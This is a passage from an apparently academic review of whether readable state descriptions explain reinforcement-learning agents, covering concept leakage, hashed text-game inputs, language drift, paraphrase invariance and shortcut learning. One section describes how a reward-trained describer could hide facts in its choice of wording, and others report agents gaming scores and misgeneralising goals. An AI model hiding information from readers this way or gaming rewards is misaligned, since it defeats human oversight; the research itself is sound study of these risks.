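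Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two soft models that both scored 100% on the concepts and the task. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as the true concepts allowed, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because its final layer depended on decimals that the correction had erased. The same thing seems to happen in a model Park tested, which learned its concepts without human labels. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% as Park corrected 50 of its 143 concepts. Some of that drop may have another cause, since the model has no yes-or-no values and each correction has to overwrite a score on a continuous scale.

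Leakage is most likely when the concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the named features records. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade will then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

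*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%. Corrections still improved the second model, because its training had rewarded right answers when the true concepts were filled in. The two models also gave most weight to nearly the same concepts for each species.

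This is a good defence of leaky models as classifiers that people can correct, but these models no longer provide the negative guarantee. A person who reads the 22 concepts can't rule out that the model used any given feature of the image, since the 500 other values may contain it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either when its concepts are incomplete. Incomplete concepts do seem unable to fully explain the bird's actual species, but they seem to fully explain a hard model's output, since that output depends only on the concepts even when it is wrong.

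Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage by construction, because the part that predicts the concepts trains separately from the part that uses them, and only a 1 or a 0 passes between the two. Their definition of leakage counts only information beyond what the true concept would reveal, so a model with no leakage could still guess the colour of most doors from the lock, as in the red-door example.

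A state description written by fixed rules, like the one in the Doom experiments, is close to a hard model because it consists of separate words that the policy doesn't influence. A captioning model that learns from the agent's rewards also produces separate words, but it isn't trained independently of the policy.

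## Whether the words mean the same to the agent as to the reader

Someone who reads "a red key lies two steps to your left" knows that keys open locks and that "crimson" means nearly the same as "red". An agent that has learned only from rewards may know neither. It can score well by linking that exact sentence to whichever action earned points, and could do the same with a meaningless code. The third premise of the 2019 argument, that the words mean the same to the agent as to the reader, therefore needs evidence beyond a high score.

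### Text games played from random codes

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, replaced the words with codes to see how much an agent's score would fall. They used 12 games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures written for human players. Their agent, a deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), has one encoder that turns the state description into a vector and another that does the same for each permitted command. A further network combines the two vectors into an estimate of future reward, and the agent mostly picks commands with high estimates. The encoders learn only from the game's rewards.

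Yao and colleagues trained this agent on the normal text and on three variations. The first cut each description down to the name of the location, such as "Living Room", but left the commands in words. The second replaced every description and command with a code. The third kept the text and added a training task called inverse dynamics, in which the network gets the vectors for two successive descriptions and must produce the command that came between them. If a rug covers the floor in one description and a trap door has appeared in the next, the answer is "move rug". This helps the vectors retain the details that matter in the game. The agent also earned extra reward for exploring where its answers were still poor.

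The codes came from a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. That number seeds a random-number generator, which produces the vector. Without hashing, "you are carrying a brass lantern" and "you are carrying a brass lamp" get similar vectors because they share most of their words, so what the agent learns about one largely carries over to the other. With hashing, their vectors are no more similar to each other than to the vector for a description of a cliff. The agent can still tell any two texts apart, but it can't tell which ones are similar.

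The final scores, averaged over the 12 games as a share of each game's maximum, were 0.21 with normal text, 0.25 with codes, 0.23 with inverse dynamics and 0.12 with location names only. The codes lowered the score in just one game, Zork I, and nearly doubled it in another. Their small lead probably means little, since it rests on three runs per game. It also disappeared when Yao and colleagues varied the games' random events, which brought normal text, codes and inverse dynamics all to about 0.17. But the codes did not lower scores overall, because the agent needed to tell situations apart and could do that as well with codes as with sentences.

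Yao and colleagues also tested whether an encoder trained on one game helps in a similar one. They froze the encoders from Zork I and trained only the rest of each agent on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The inverse-dynamics agent scored about 1 point out of 7, more than any agent had reached after ten times as much training on Zork III alone. The coded agent scored about 0.3, the same as an agent with nothing transferred from Zork I. The ordinary text agent scored even lower. Its encoder had probably learned to associate the words in Zork I more with where that game awards points than with their meanings in English.

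The coded agent's log would be easy to follow with the original sentences restored. The player enters the living room, moves the rug, finds a trap door and opens it. But the agent never received the word "rug", only an arbitrary vector for each whole text. The first two premises hold, because people can read the descriptions and the agent acts on a code that identifies each one. The guarantee about identical descriptions also holds, but a reader's other expectations fail. If the game said "hatch" instead of "trap door", a person would expect the same action, but this would be an entirely new situation for the coded agent.

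These results show that an ordinary text agent's score can't establish that it treats words as more than labels, though they don't prove that it treats them only as labels. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual test, in which agents are trained and tested on the same game. Events mostly unfold in the same way each time, and the agents choose from a short list of valid commands, so they can memorise what worked.

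### Where codes fall short

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, found a limit to memorising. They kept the text encoders and added a code for two things the current description leaves out: the player's exact location and the latest description of every known place. The code helps when, for example, the agent needs a lantern it passed several rooms ago. Their agent's average score on six Jericho games was 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the plain DRRN, though improvements to the encoders also contributed.

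When Gu and colleagues removed the text encoders and left only codes, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.21. Codes from the game's own record of the state, which distinguish situations perfectly, scored only slightly higher, with 0.37 with the text encoders and 0.22 without. The loss varied greatly between games. The score dropped from 51 to 4 in Zork I, but only from 289 to 281 in Detective.

When a single code represents the whole state, the agent treats every small change as a new situation. A room with its window ajar and the same room with its window open get unrelated vectors, so the agent has to learn what to do in each separately. Ten such details with two settings each make 1,024 situations. The coded agent of 2021 avoided the worst of this problem because it had separate codes for the latest message, the player's possessions and the location, so two situations with the same possessions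 still shared part of their representation.

So similarity between descriptions matters when there are many situations, and an agent that uses it isn't treating each text as an arbitrary label. But these encoders learn from one game at a time. They can learn that two sentences share most of their words, or that the game treats two objects alike, but they have no other way to learn that a lamp is much like a lantern, which is the kind of knowledge a reader relies on all the time.

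### Word meanings from pretraining

A pretrained language model gets this knowledge from ordinary text before it plays a game. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) compared agents that used these models with one that used codes. The agents played games about household tasks, such as putting an apple where it belongs. With familiar vocabulary, the agent using codes scored 0.58 and the agent using the language model Albert scored 0.66. With new vocabulary, the agent using codes fell to 0.15, while the Albert agent scored 0.65. The score of an agent using another model, RoBERTa, fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

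In those comparisons the language models' weights stayed fixed. When Gruppi and colleagues also trained the weights on the game's rewards, the agents learned less effectively and coped worse with reworded text. The training also changed the word vectors. In Zork I, "bloody axe" moved towards "kitchen" because the two occur close together in a stretch of the game that earns points. Gruppi and colleagues call this semantic degeneration. A person who reads "kitchen" in that agent's log cannot tell that the agent now represents the word as closer to "bloody axe".

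*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports what amounts to a modern version of the code test on large language models. The researchers gave models 360 planning tasks, such as delivering packages by truck, written in a formal language. They then replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
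|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

DRRN trained on its codes for 100,000 steps, whereas these models received each task in a prompt without further training. Their drops in performance suggest that they normally use the meanings of the names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found the same when they renamed only the relations in a block-stacking puzzle. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the puzzle's correct solutions had not changed.

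The table also suggests that success is poor evidence of shared meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks without meaningful names, so it could solve most of them without relying on the names. In some cases it seems to have restored the meanings itself, since its reasoning often identified a familiar puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from the structure of the rules alone.

The ordinary meanings of words can also mislead a model. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out the state of a game after five moves. Averaged over 35 games, it was exactly right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings and 52% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". On a measure that gives credit for partly correct states, random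 strings did slightly better than the original names, but dictionary words still did worse than random strings. This is probably because the model can't entirely ignore what "chair" usually means. In a trading game whose author had forgotten two sensible rules, the Gemini models behaved as though those rules were there.

Even invented words can carry meaning for an agent. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) tested Claude Opus on opening locked doors in a game whose objects had nonsense names like "mifkand" and "varmkey". It solved 24 of 40 games, but made up a fantasy story around the names, including a "rune-sphere" that doesn't exist in the game. With single letters as names, it solved 26 and invented nothing. With random strings, it solved none because it lost track of which object was which.

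A reader and an agent may share a word's dictionary meaning, but the reader may still miss an association that affects the agent's action. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a signal to a partner, who guesses the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since the players have never agreed what the light means, the best choice is to give up 5 points to show the partner the animal. When Hayler and colleagues changed "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light, GPT models made this choice more often and Qwen3-14B made it less often, although the payoffs were the same. In one game with the original wording, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, each treating its own convention as the natural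 one.

Pretraining therefore largely removes the worry about arbitrary labels, at least for models that keep what they learned from ordinary text. But an agent may not use this knowledge when it acts. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, agents trained on rewards retained a synonym's meaning but picked up the object less reliably when the instruction named it by that synonym.

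### Language drift

When a describer trains on the agent's rewards, its use of words may also move away from normal English, a change researchers call language drift. The closest experiments pair a program that writes a message with another that acts on it.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two programs that had already learned to translate, one from French into English and the other from that English into German. The first program's reward was then log p(German | English), the logarithm of the probability that the second program gave to the correct German sentence. This reward does not require the English to be good. They measured both translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

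A reader would notice that much of the English became repetitive and ungrammatical, but changes of meaning are harder to spot. One pair of programs came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child". The second program correctly turned "punk" into the German word for child, so the change was not visible in the German.

Rewarding fluent English helps, but it can't guarantee that the agent's words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Lee and colleagues point out that two programs could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In their experiment, a reward for fluency raised the English score from 12.4 to 21.6. Adding a reward for matching a picture of the scene raised it to 23.7, and with both rewards they saw no cases like "punk".

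Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used human readers to test for drift. A speaker program described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. When the speaker had never learned from human language, the listener program it trained with was right 98% of the time, but people who got its messages were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Another speaker started as an ordinary image captioner, and people picked the right picture from its captions 78% of the time. After that speaker was trained on the listener's success, people's score fell to 62%, while the listener program scored 82%.

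Lazaridou and colleagues then limited the speaker to choosing among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training also adjusted how both programs processed images, the listener program scored 96% and people 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people could only guess, but the listener program picked correctly. The phrase had presumably come to stand for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or even the brightness of the image. Checking the description against the scene would not reveal this, because the description is accurate. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) likewise uses games with human partners to look for it, because BLEU scores don't measure it.

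More recent work on drift mostly concerns reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that the language can drift without limit if training rewards only the final answer, whereas training on example texts limits the drift. To see what happens in practice, they also trained three small models on school mathematics problems and had other models guess the answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the models, reasoning was harder to follow after training on rewards than after training on examples, and separate runs drifted in different directions. The third could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no drift.

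Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because their measure of drift includes the answers, so a model that gives better answers than people do counts as drifting even if its reasoning is in perfect English. In the translation experiment, readable English did not reduce performance. When Lee and colleagues froze the first program and trained only the second, the German score still rose to 22.4, most of the way to 24.5. With the rewards for fluency and for matching the picture, it reached 27.9.

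## Ambiguity: one situation, many sentences

Even if an agent and its reader agree on what words mean, several sentences can describe one scene, and one sentence can fit several scenes. Schwartz and colleagues thought that coping with ambiguity would make an agent more transparent. They used "ambiguity" to mean that one scene can be described in many ways, whereas the word normally means that one sentence has several meanings. These two kinds of ambiguity affect a reader in nearly opposite ways.

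### Ambiguity, paraphrase, vagueness and omission

In Doom, "There is a demon and a medikit on the left" is ambiguous because it could mean that both are on the left or that only the medikit is. Paraphrase variation is the reverse, with different sentences describing the same scene, such as "Two demons are on your left" and "On your left there are two demons". A vague word has a single meaning with no sharp boundary, so nobody can say exactly how far away a demon must be to stop being "near". An omission is a fact that the text leaves out, such as whether the demon is facing the player.

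Ambiguity and vagueness can confuse a reader more than they confuse the agent. Suppose the describer's rules always apply "on the left" to the medikit alone. The agent can learn this from its rewards, since turning left never helps it hit the demon, but a person reading a few lines of the log has to guess which objects the phrase covers. A describer may also write "near" for every object in the bottom row of screen patches. The policy then receives an exact category, but a reader can't tell where "near" ends without knowing the rule. Publishing the describer's rules solves both problems, but it doesn't restore an omitted fact, which neither the agent nor the reader has.

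*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tests omission and paraphrase separately, although on a robot's instructions rather than its state descriptions. The researchers kept an apple in the same place and changed only the wording of the command to put it in a pan. The robot's policy, π0.5, was sensitive to paraphrasing and to too little or too much detail. With "Put the apple away", which leaves out the pan, the arm moved at random instead of toward the apple. A paraphrase shouldn't change what a good policy does, but a missing fact may be a reason to act differently, for example by looking around first. If a test mixes the two, researchers can't tell whether a change in behavior is a fault or a sensible reaction.

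### Three sentences about a missed shot

Schwartz and colleagues describe one event, a player shooting and missing, in three ways: "The monster dodged your bullet", "You shot the wall" and "The player shot and missed". All three could be true of the same moment, but they convey different information. "The monster dodged your bullet" implies that there is a monster and that it is still alive. "You shot the wall" could also describe target practice in an empty room. "The player shot and missed" implies a target without identifying it, and doesn't mention where the bullet went.

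An agent told that a monster dodged should probably shoot again, but an agent told only that it hit the wall may have nothing to shoot at. The three sentences differ mostly in what they leave out, so a policy that reacted identically to all of them would be wasting information, and one that reacted differently would not be failing to recognize paraphrases.

The describer in the Doom experiments could not have produced these sentences, because it reported only which objects were in which patch of the screen. It picked one of its ten sentence generators at random for each patch, so a scene with 31 patches had 10³¹ possible wordings. The agent couldn't memorise whole descriptions, because it would almost never have received the same long one twice.

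The agent could still have learned the ten sentence patterns one by one. Schwartz and colleagues did not train an agent on a single generator for comparison, or test one on wordings absent from its training, so their results don't show whether the varied wording made the agents respond to content. They discuss the random wording as another source of noise that the text agents withstood.

Rewording a state without changing its meaning is hard, even when researchers try to. Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the states of a grid game and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on three rods. In one rewording, a rod with discs 4, 3, 2 and 1 "holds the sequence 'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'". Another places boxes at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4) and calls all three positions corners, though (2, 2) is not one. If an agent acts differently after a rewording like these,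 the cause may be a flaw in the rewording.

### The "cornerstone" claim

Schwartz and colleagues call coping with ambiguity "a cornerstone for Explainable Artificial Intelligence" and add that it makes black-box models more transparent. They cite *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), which never discusses linguistic ambiguity or paraphrase. Samek and colleagues give four main reasons for wanting explanations: to check a system, to improve it, to learn from it and to comply with the law. Language comes up only in one of their three experiments, where a network sorts newsgroup posts by topic and the researchers score the words that led to its choice. Schwartz and colleagues may have cited the paper only to point readers to the field, but they offer no other support for their claim.

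The claim may still be right if it means that training on varied wording makes a policy depend on content rather than phrasing. A policy that has learned to respond the same way to ten different sentences is more likely to be using what they have in common. This would help readers, who tend to remember the content of a log and forget its phrasing. It would also serve an aim that Samek and colleagues do discuss, making sure that a system such as a self-driving car relies on the right features. Experiments are needed to test whether varied training has this effect.

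Alternatively, the point may be that different readers need different sentences. A programmer might want coordinates, while a newcomer to the game would prefer "a monster is close on your left". But the agent acts on only one of these texts. Anyone who reads the other has to assume that the agent would have acted the same way on it, so this interpretation also depends on a policy that responds to content rather than wording.

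If "ambiguity" has its usual meaning, more of it makes an explanation worse. If the log contains "There is a demon and a medikit on the left" and the agent turns left, the reader can't tell whether it is attacking the demon or collecting the medikit. The agent may handle the ambiguity well, but it does so inside the network, where the reader can't see how.

### Measuring invariance to paraphrase

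A policy is invariant to paraphrase if it gives every action the same probability whichever wording it receives. For two wordings d₁ and d₂ of one situation, the distance between the resulting action distributions is

D = ½ · Σₐ |π(a | d₁) − π(a | d₂)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. Suppose a policy shoots with probability 0.9 and turns with probability 0.1 after one wording, but the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 after the other. Both differences are 0.3, so D is half of 0.6, or 0.3. A distance of 0 means that the wording makes no difference, and a distance of 1 means that the two wordings never lead to the same action.

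Small distances can add up over a game. If D is only 0.02 at each of 20 steps, the change in wording may alter at least one action in up to a third of games, so it makes sense to report the largest distance as well as the average over many situations. A tester should also compare situations that call for different actions, where the distance ought to be large, because a policy that always shoots has a distance of 0 for every pair of paraphrases.

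Most experiments instead report success rates, which are a rougher guide because an agent can succeed equally often by different routes. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four language models on ordinary language tasks and found that one wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results for single examples came from the particular combination of wording and example. Two wordings can therefore have similar average scores even though the model often responds differently to them on individual examples.

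### One observation in five formats

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) tests how much reward-trained agents depend on the form of their prompts. The researchers used PPO to train language models with 78 million to 7 billion parameters. The agents played BabyAI-Text and TWC-Medium, a game about putting household objects in their proper places. Every prompt contained the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the items the agent was carrying.

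Format P0 puts each of these on its own line, and P1 changes their order. P2 encloses each part in tags, as in a web page's source code, while P3 runs everything together as prose. Aissi and colleagues reserved P4, which has different headings and another order, for testing. In their example from the household game, the sentences describing the kitchen are identical in all five formats, so the experiment changes only the text around the state description. This is a milder test than rewording the description, which makes a failure more worrying.

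After training on P0 alone, the 78-million and 780-million-parameter models succeeded in more than 90% of household games with that format, up from at most 45% before training. Success fell by more than 30% when the prompt switched to P3 in the household games and to P2 in BabyAI-Text. Larger models had the same problem. One with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 90% of household games with P0 but in 72 to 79% with the next three formats. In one game with P2, the 780-million-parameter agent went back and forth between two actions four times before it made progress.

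Aissi and colleagues also measured the similarity of the models' internal vectors, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In the smallest model, different situations described in the same format had an average similarity of 0.99, while the same situation described in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. The vectors evidently reflected the format more than the situation. They must still have contained a good deal of information about the situation, since the agent won most of its games, but that information lay in small differences between vectors.

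Aissi and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the models' most likely action. Before training, the inventory mattered most in P1, and the list of possible actions mattered most in P0 and P2. After training on P0, the goal mattered more than that list in P0 prompts, but the emphasis still shifted in the other formats. This is a problem for readers because every format presents the same facts in a readable way, but how much each fact matters to the model depends on the layout.

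Aissi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train on all four formats from P0 to P3. The other kept the game training on P0 alone but added a contrastive loss, a penalty that compares internal vectors. It pulls together the vectors for one situation in different formats and pushes apart the vectors for different situations. They then tested both in the household game with the unfamiliar format P4:

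| Model size (parameters) | Success after training on four formats | Success with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 78 million | 77% | 92% |
| 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

Training on four formats made success more even across them, but it did not match the best score from training on one. Inside the smallest model, the similarity between formats stayed at 0.37, and the parts of the prompt that mattered still varied between formats. The model had apparently learned what to do in each format separately. The Doom agents could have done the same with their ten generators, so varied training doesn't guarantee that a policy will depend on content.

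The contrastive loss had more effect on the vectors. Similarity between formats rose to 0.81 in the smallest model, and the same parts of the prompt tended to matter in each format. Accuracy at counting the objects in a written account of a game rose to 52%, compared with 25% after training on four formats. But different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.91, so the vectors still depended heavily on the format.

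The fix was incomplete in other ways too. In BabyAI-Text, the smallest model averaged only 52% success with the contrastive loss, and its results still varied between formats. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did about equally well there with P0, P1 and P2 but worse with the prose of P3. P4 was also not very new to the models, because it repeats P3's introduction and the usual description of the room.

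Sadrieh found less benefit from a related contrastive method when training models to follow instructions, without reinforcement learning. The method did not reliably reduce the variation between wordings, and its gains on the training data did not carry over to the test data. Learning from several wordings at once may be difficult because they can push the same parameter in opposite directions. In Sadrieh's experiments, at least two wordings did this for 57% of the trainable parameters, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their size. Methods that resolve such conflicts nearly halved the variation between wordings when all of a model's weights were trainable.

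### Changing the words themselves

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* rewords the goals of a household text game in 29 ways but leaves the state descriptions unchanged. Agents trained on rewards lost between 32 and 52% of their original success rate, and one of the best fell from 95.8 to 61.8%. Replacing a noun with a synonym, such as "book" with "novel", did the most harm, while adding a word, as in "hardcover book", did little.

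Given a full list of the game's object names, the larger agents matched synonyms to names with nearly 80% accuracy. During play, though, when the goal used a synonym, an agent that had found the right object took it at only 20 to 56% of its opportunities, compared with over 90% when the goal used the game's own name. Some hesitation may be reasonable, because an agent sent to fetch a novel that finds a "book" can't be sure there isn't a "novel" elsewhere.

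To fix this, the researchers used a program that replaces the synonym with the game's own name before the text reaches the agent. This raised the 61.8% to 77.4% without retraining. A fixed vocabulary gives the agent less variation to handle and makes the log easier to search. But the log has to contain the text after the replacement, because that is what the agent acts on.

Reward training on a narrow range of wordings seems to cause part of the problem. *PromptRL* (2026) describes a similar pattern in text-to-image generators. One reward-trained generator fell from 0.92 to 0.81 on a standard test when its prompts were paraphrased, while a pretrained model did as well as before or better. But language models with no reward training in the household game also lost 21 to 46% of their success when goals were reworded, so other causes must contribute.

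Wording can also change the choices of language models that rely only on a prompt. Hayler and colleagues, who relabelled the light signals in their cat-and-dog game, also translated the whole description into German. They left the rules and payoffs unchanged and asked each model for its move 100 times from the same position. In German, Qwen3-14B was more likely to end the game at once for a small, certain reward. Repeated sampling estimates the action distributions that D compares, although Hayler and colleagues show the shifts only in charts. The result also matters for giving each reader a suitable version, because the agent might have acted differently on even an accurate German translation of an English log.

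The biggest change for which Hayler and colleagues give figures came from adding a new fact, not from paraphrase. GPT-5.2 at first paid to show its partner the animal in about 75% of cases. This fell to about 5% when they added a sentence saying that the partner was a copy of the same model. Even a policy that is perfectly invariant to paraphrase could respond to that fact.

### Information in the choice of words

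A describer can also use paraphrases to pass on facts that the text doesn't state. Suppose a describer trained on the agent's rewards writes "Two demons are on your left" when the gun is loaded and "On your left there are two demons" when it is empty. Both sentences are true and mean the same to a reader, but the agent can learn from the wording whether it has ammunition. A choice among ten wordings can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so one choice for each of 31 patches can carry up to about 103 bits that a reader wouldn't notice.

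If the describer chooses its wording at random, without regard to the scene, the wording can't carry such a message. With C for the content of the description, W for its wording and O for the observation,

I(W;O | C) = 0.

The describer in the Doom experiments chooses its wording at random, so someone who already knows the content learns nothing more about the scene from the wording. Schwartz and colleagues regarded this randomness as noise for the agent, but it also lets a reader draw stronger conclusions.

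If the wording is chosen at random, any two scenes with the same content lead to the same action probabilities, averaged over the wordings, even if the policy is not invariant to paraphrase. Otherwise, a reader can be sure only that identical strings lead to identical probabilities. In the earlier example, the agent shot with probability 0.9 after one wording and 0.6 after the other. If the two wordings are equally likely, it shoots with probability 0.75, whatever else is true of the scene. A table of 27 rows can therefore describe a policy without memory in the simplified Doom with three patches, even if ten wordings per patch produce 27,000 different strings.

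A second program could give the same protection to a describer that learns from rewards, by extracting the content of each description and rewriting it in random wording. It would have to remake every choice of wording and order, because any choice it kept from the original, such as the order of the sentences, could still carry a message.

Rewording a sentence also can't remove a message conveyed by the choice of which facts to mention. Lazaridou and colleagues' listener program got more information from the caption "Mike has a hat" than people did. "Mike is wearing a hat" might well have had the same effect, because it mentions the same fact.

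If a policy is invariant to paraphrase, a reader can ignore phrasing but still has to find out what the policy does with the content. One Doom policy might always attack the nearest demon, while another collects medikits and ignores demons. Both could be invariant to paraphrase. With three patches, a reader could tell them apart from the 27 rows. With 31 patches and ten wordings for each, invariance reduces the number of cases from about 6 × 10⁴⁵ strings to 6 × 10¹⁴ situations, which is still far too many for anyone to read.

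## The objection that a description explains the input and not the decision

Someone who asks why an agent turned left wants to know how the situation led to that choice. A state description d(o) gives the situation but not the policy π, which connects the description to the action, and many different policies can fit the same log of descriptions and actions. A critic can therefore accept the first three premises of the 2019 argument and still object that none of them explains why the agent chose its action. This objection applies only to the strong reading of the fourth premise. It does not affect the weak reading, because a reader does learn what information the agent had.

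### Inputs, models and decisions

Surveys of the field already separate interpreting an agent's input from interpreting its decisions. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject into interpretable inputs, models and decision-making. The inputs are the agent's observations and anything else it receives, such as a breakdown of the task into stages. The models cover how the environment responds to actions and which outcomes earn reward. Decision-making, the core of the survey, covers the policy and the value function.

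Glanois and colleagues call readable inputs a "first step" and say they are arguably necessary for understanding an agent's decisions, but they don't suggest that such inputs are sufficient. Most of the inputs they discuss are lists of objects and relations, but the same reasoning applies to sentences.

Glanois and colleagues call a model decomposable if a person can intuitively understand each of its parts, meaning its inputs, parameters and calculations. A neural network that takes in state descriptions meets this standard for its inputs but not for its parameters or calculations. For the same reason, they rate a system that finds the objects in a game image and passes them to a Q-network as only partly decomposable. They also define a stricter standard, simulatability, which requires that a person could carry out the model's calculation. A small decision tree meets this standard, but a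 very deep one doesn't.

The reward can matter as much as the policy in explaining a decision. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than the rescue. An accurate description of the scene would mention the monkeys and the joey, but a reader who knew the story and not the scoring would not know why the agent stayed at the bottom.

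In his review of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 88 works that make the policy interpretable and 49 that make part of the agent's problem interpretable, such as its states or rewards. He puts methods that explain a single choice of action in a separate group.

### Two policies with nearly the same log

Suppose that every screen in a simplified Doom level shows one demon and one medikit, each on the left or the right, and the agent has to turn left or right. It earns reward for turning towards the demon. One policy has learned to do that, while another has learned to turn away from the medikit. In training, the two objects are on opposite sides in 95% of states.

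| Demon | Medikit | Share of training states | Policy that follows the demon | Policy that avoids the medikit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 47.5% | turns left | turns left |
| right | left | 47.5% | turns right | turns right |
| left | left | 2.5% | turns left | turns right |
| right | right | 2.5% | turns right | turns left |

The policies agree in the first two rows, so they take the same action in 95% of training states. If the log reads "A demon is on your left. A medikit is on your right" and the agent turns left, either policy could have produced the turn. If states were independent, a log of 20 decisions would have about a 36% chance of containing no state in which the policies differ. In a real game the chance would be higher, because a demon on the left now will probably still be there a moment later.

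The two policies make the same left turn, but the demon-following policy responds only to the demon's position and the medikit-avoiding policy only to the medikit's. In a new level that places the two objects independently, the medikit-avoiding policy turns away from the demon half the time. In a level where every medikit lies beside a demon, it does so every time. The demon-following policy handles both levels, but in a level with no demons, where the aim is to collect medikits, it has nothing to follow and may wander. The medikit-avoiding policy walks away from every medikit it meets there.

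Someone could read thousands of these true, clearly written training descriptions and still not know which failure to expect. A reader who knows Doom would probably assume that the agent was after the demon. That explanation is plausible for both policies but faithful to only one. Changing a single fact in the description and observing the agent's action would distinguish the two policies, but that requires more than reading the agent's input.

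### Shortcuts in Pong and CoinRun

The same problem occurred with Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball, so almost any description of ordinary play would fit an agent that tracks either one.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by reading a decision tree. The tree took named facts about the objects as inputs and chose a move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. For agents trained on images, maps of the important pixels had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. When the opponent was hidden, the agents that used named facts and those trained on images both scored at the level of random play.

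Readable inputs did not prevent the shortcut, although they helped people find it once the policy was readable too. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) likewise points out that reasoning about named objects doesn't remove the correlation between paddle and ball. If both facts are in the input and both predict the reward, the policy can come to rely on either.

These shortcuts are common. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of which made the game easier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. Every type of agent scored worse overall on the variations, whereas people who had practised only on the original games adapted far better. The agents that combined named facts with decision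 trees had the smallest drop, about 20%. This is mildly encouraging for readable inputs, but the benefit may come from dividing the scene into objects, whether or not the result is readable.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The agent received images, but a describer would not have exposed the problem, because "A coin lies at the far right" would have been true of every training level and is an equally good reason to head for the coin or to head right.

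Even after seeing the agent's behaviour in the new levels, Langosco and colleagues were unsure whether it was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. They needed further experiments to favour the second explanation.

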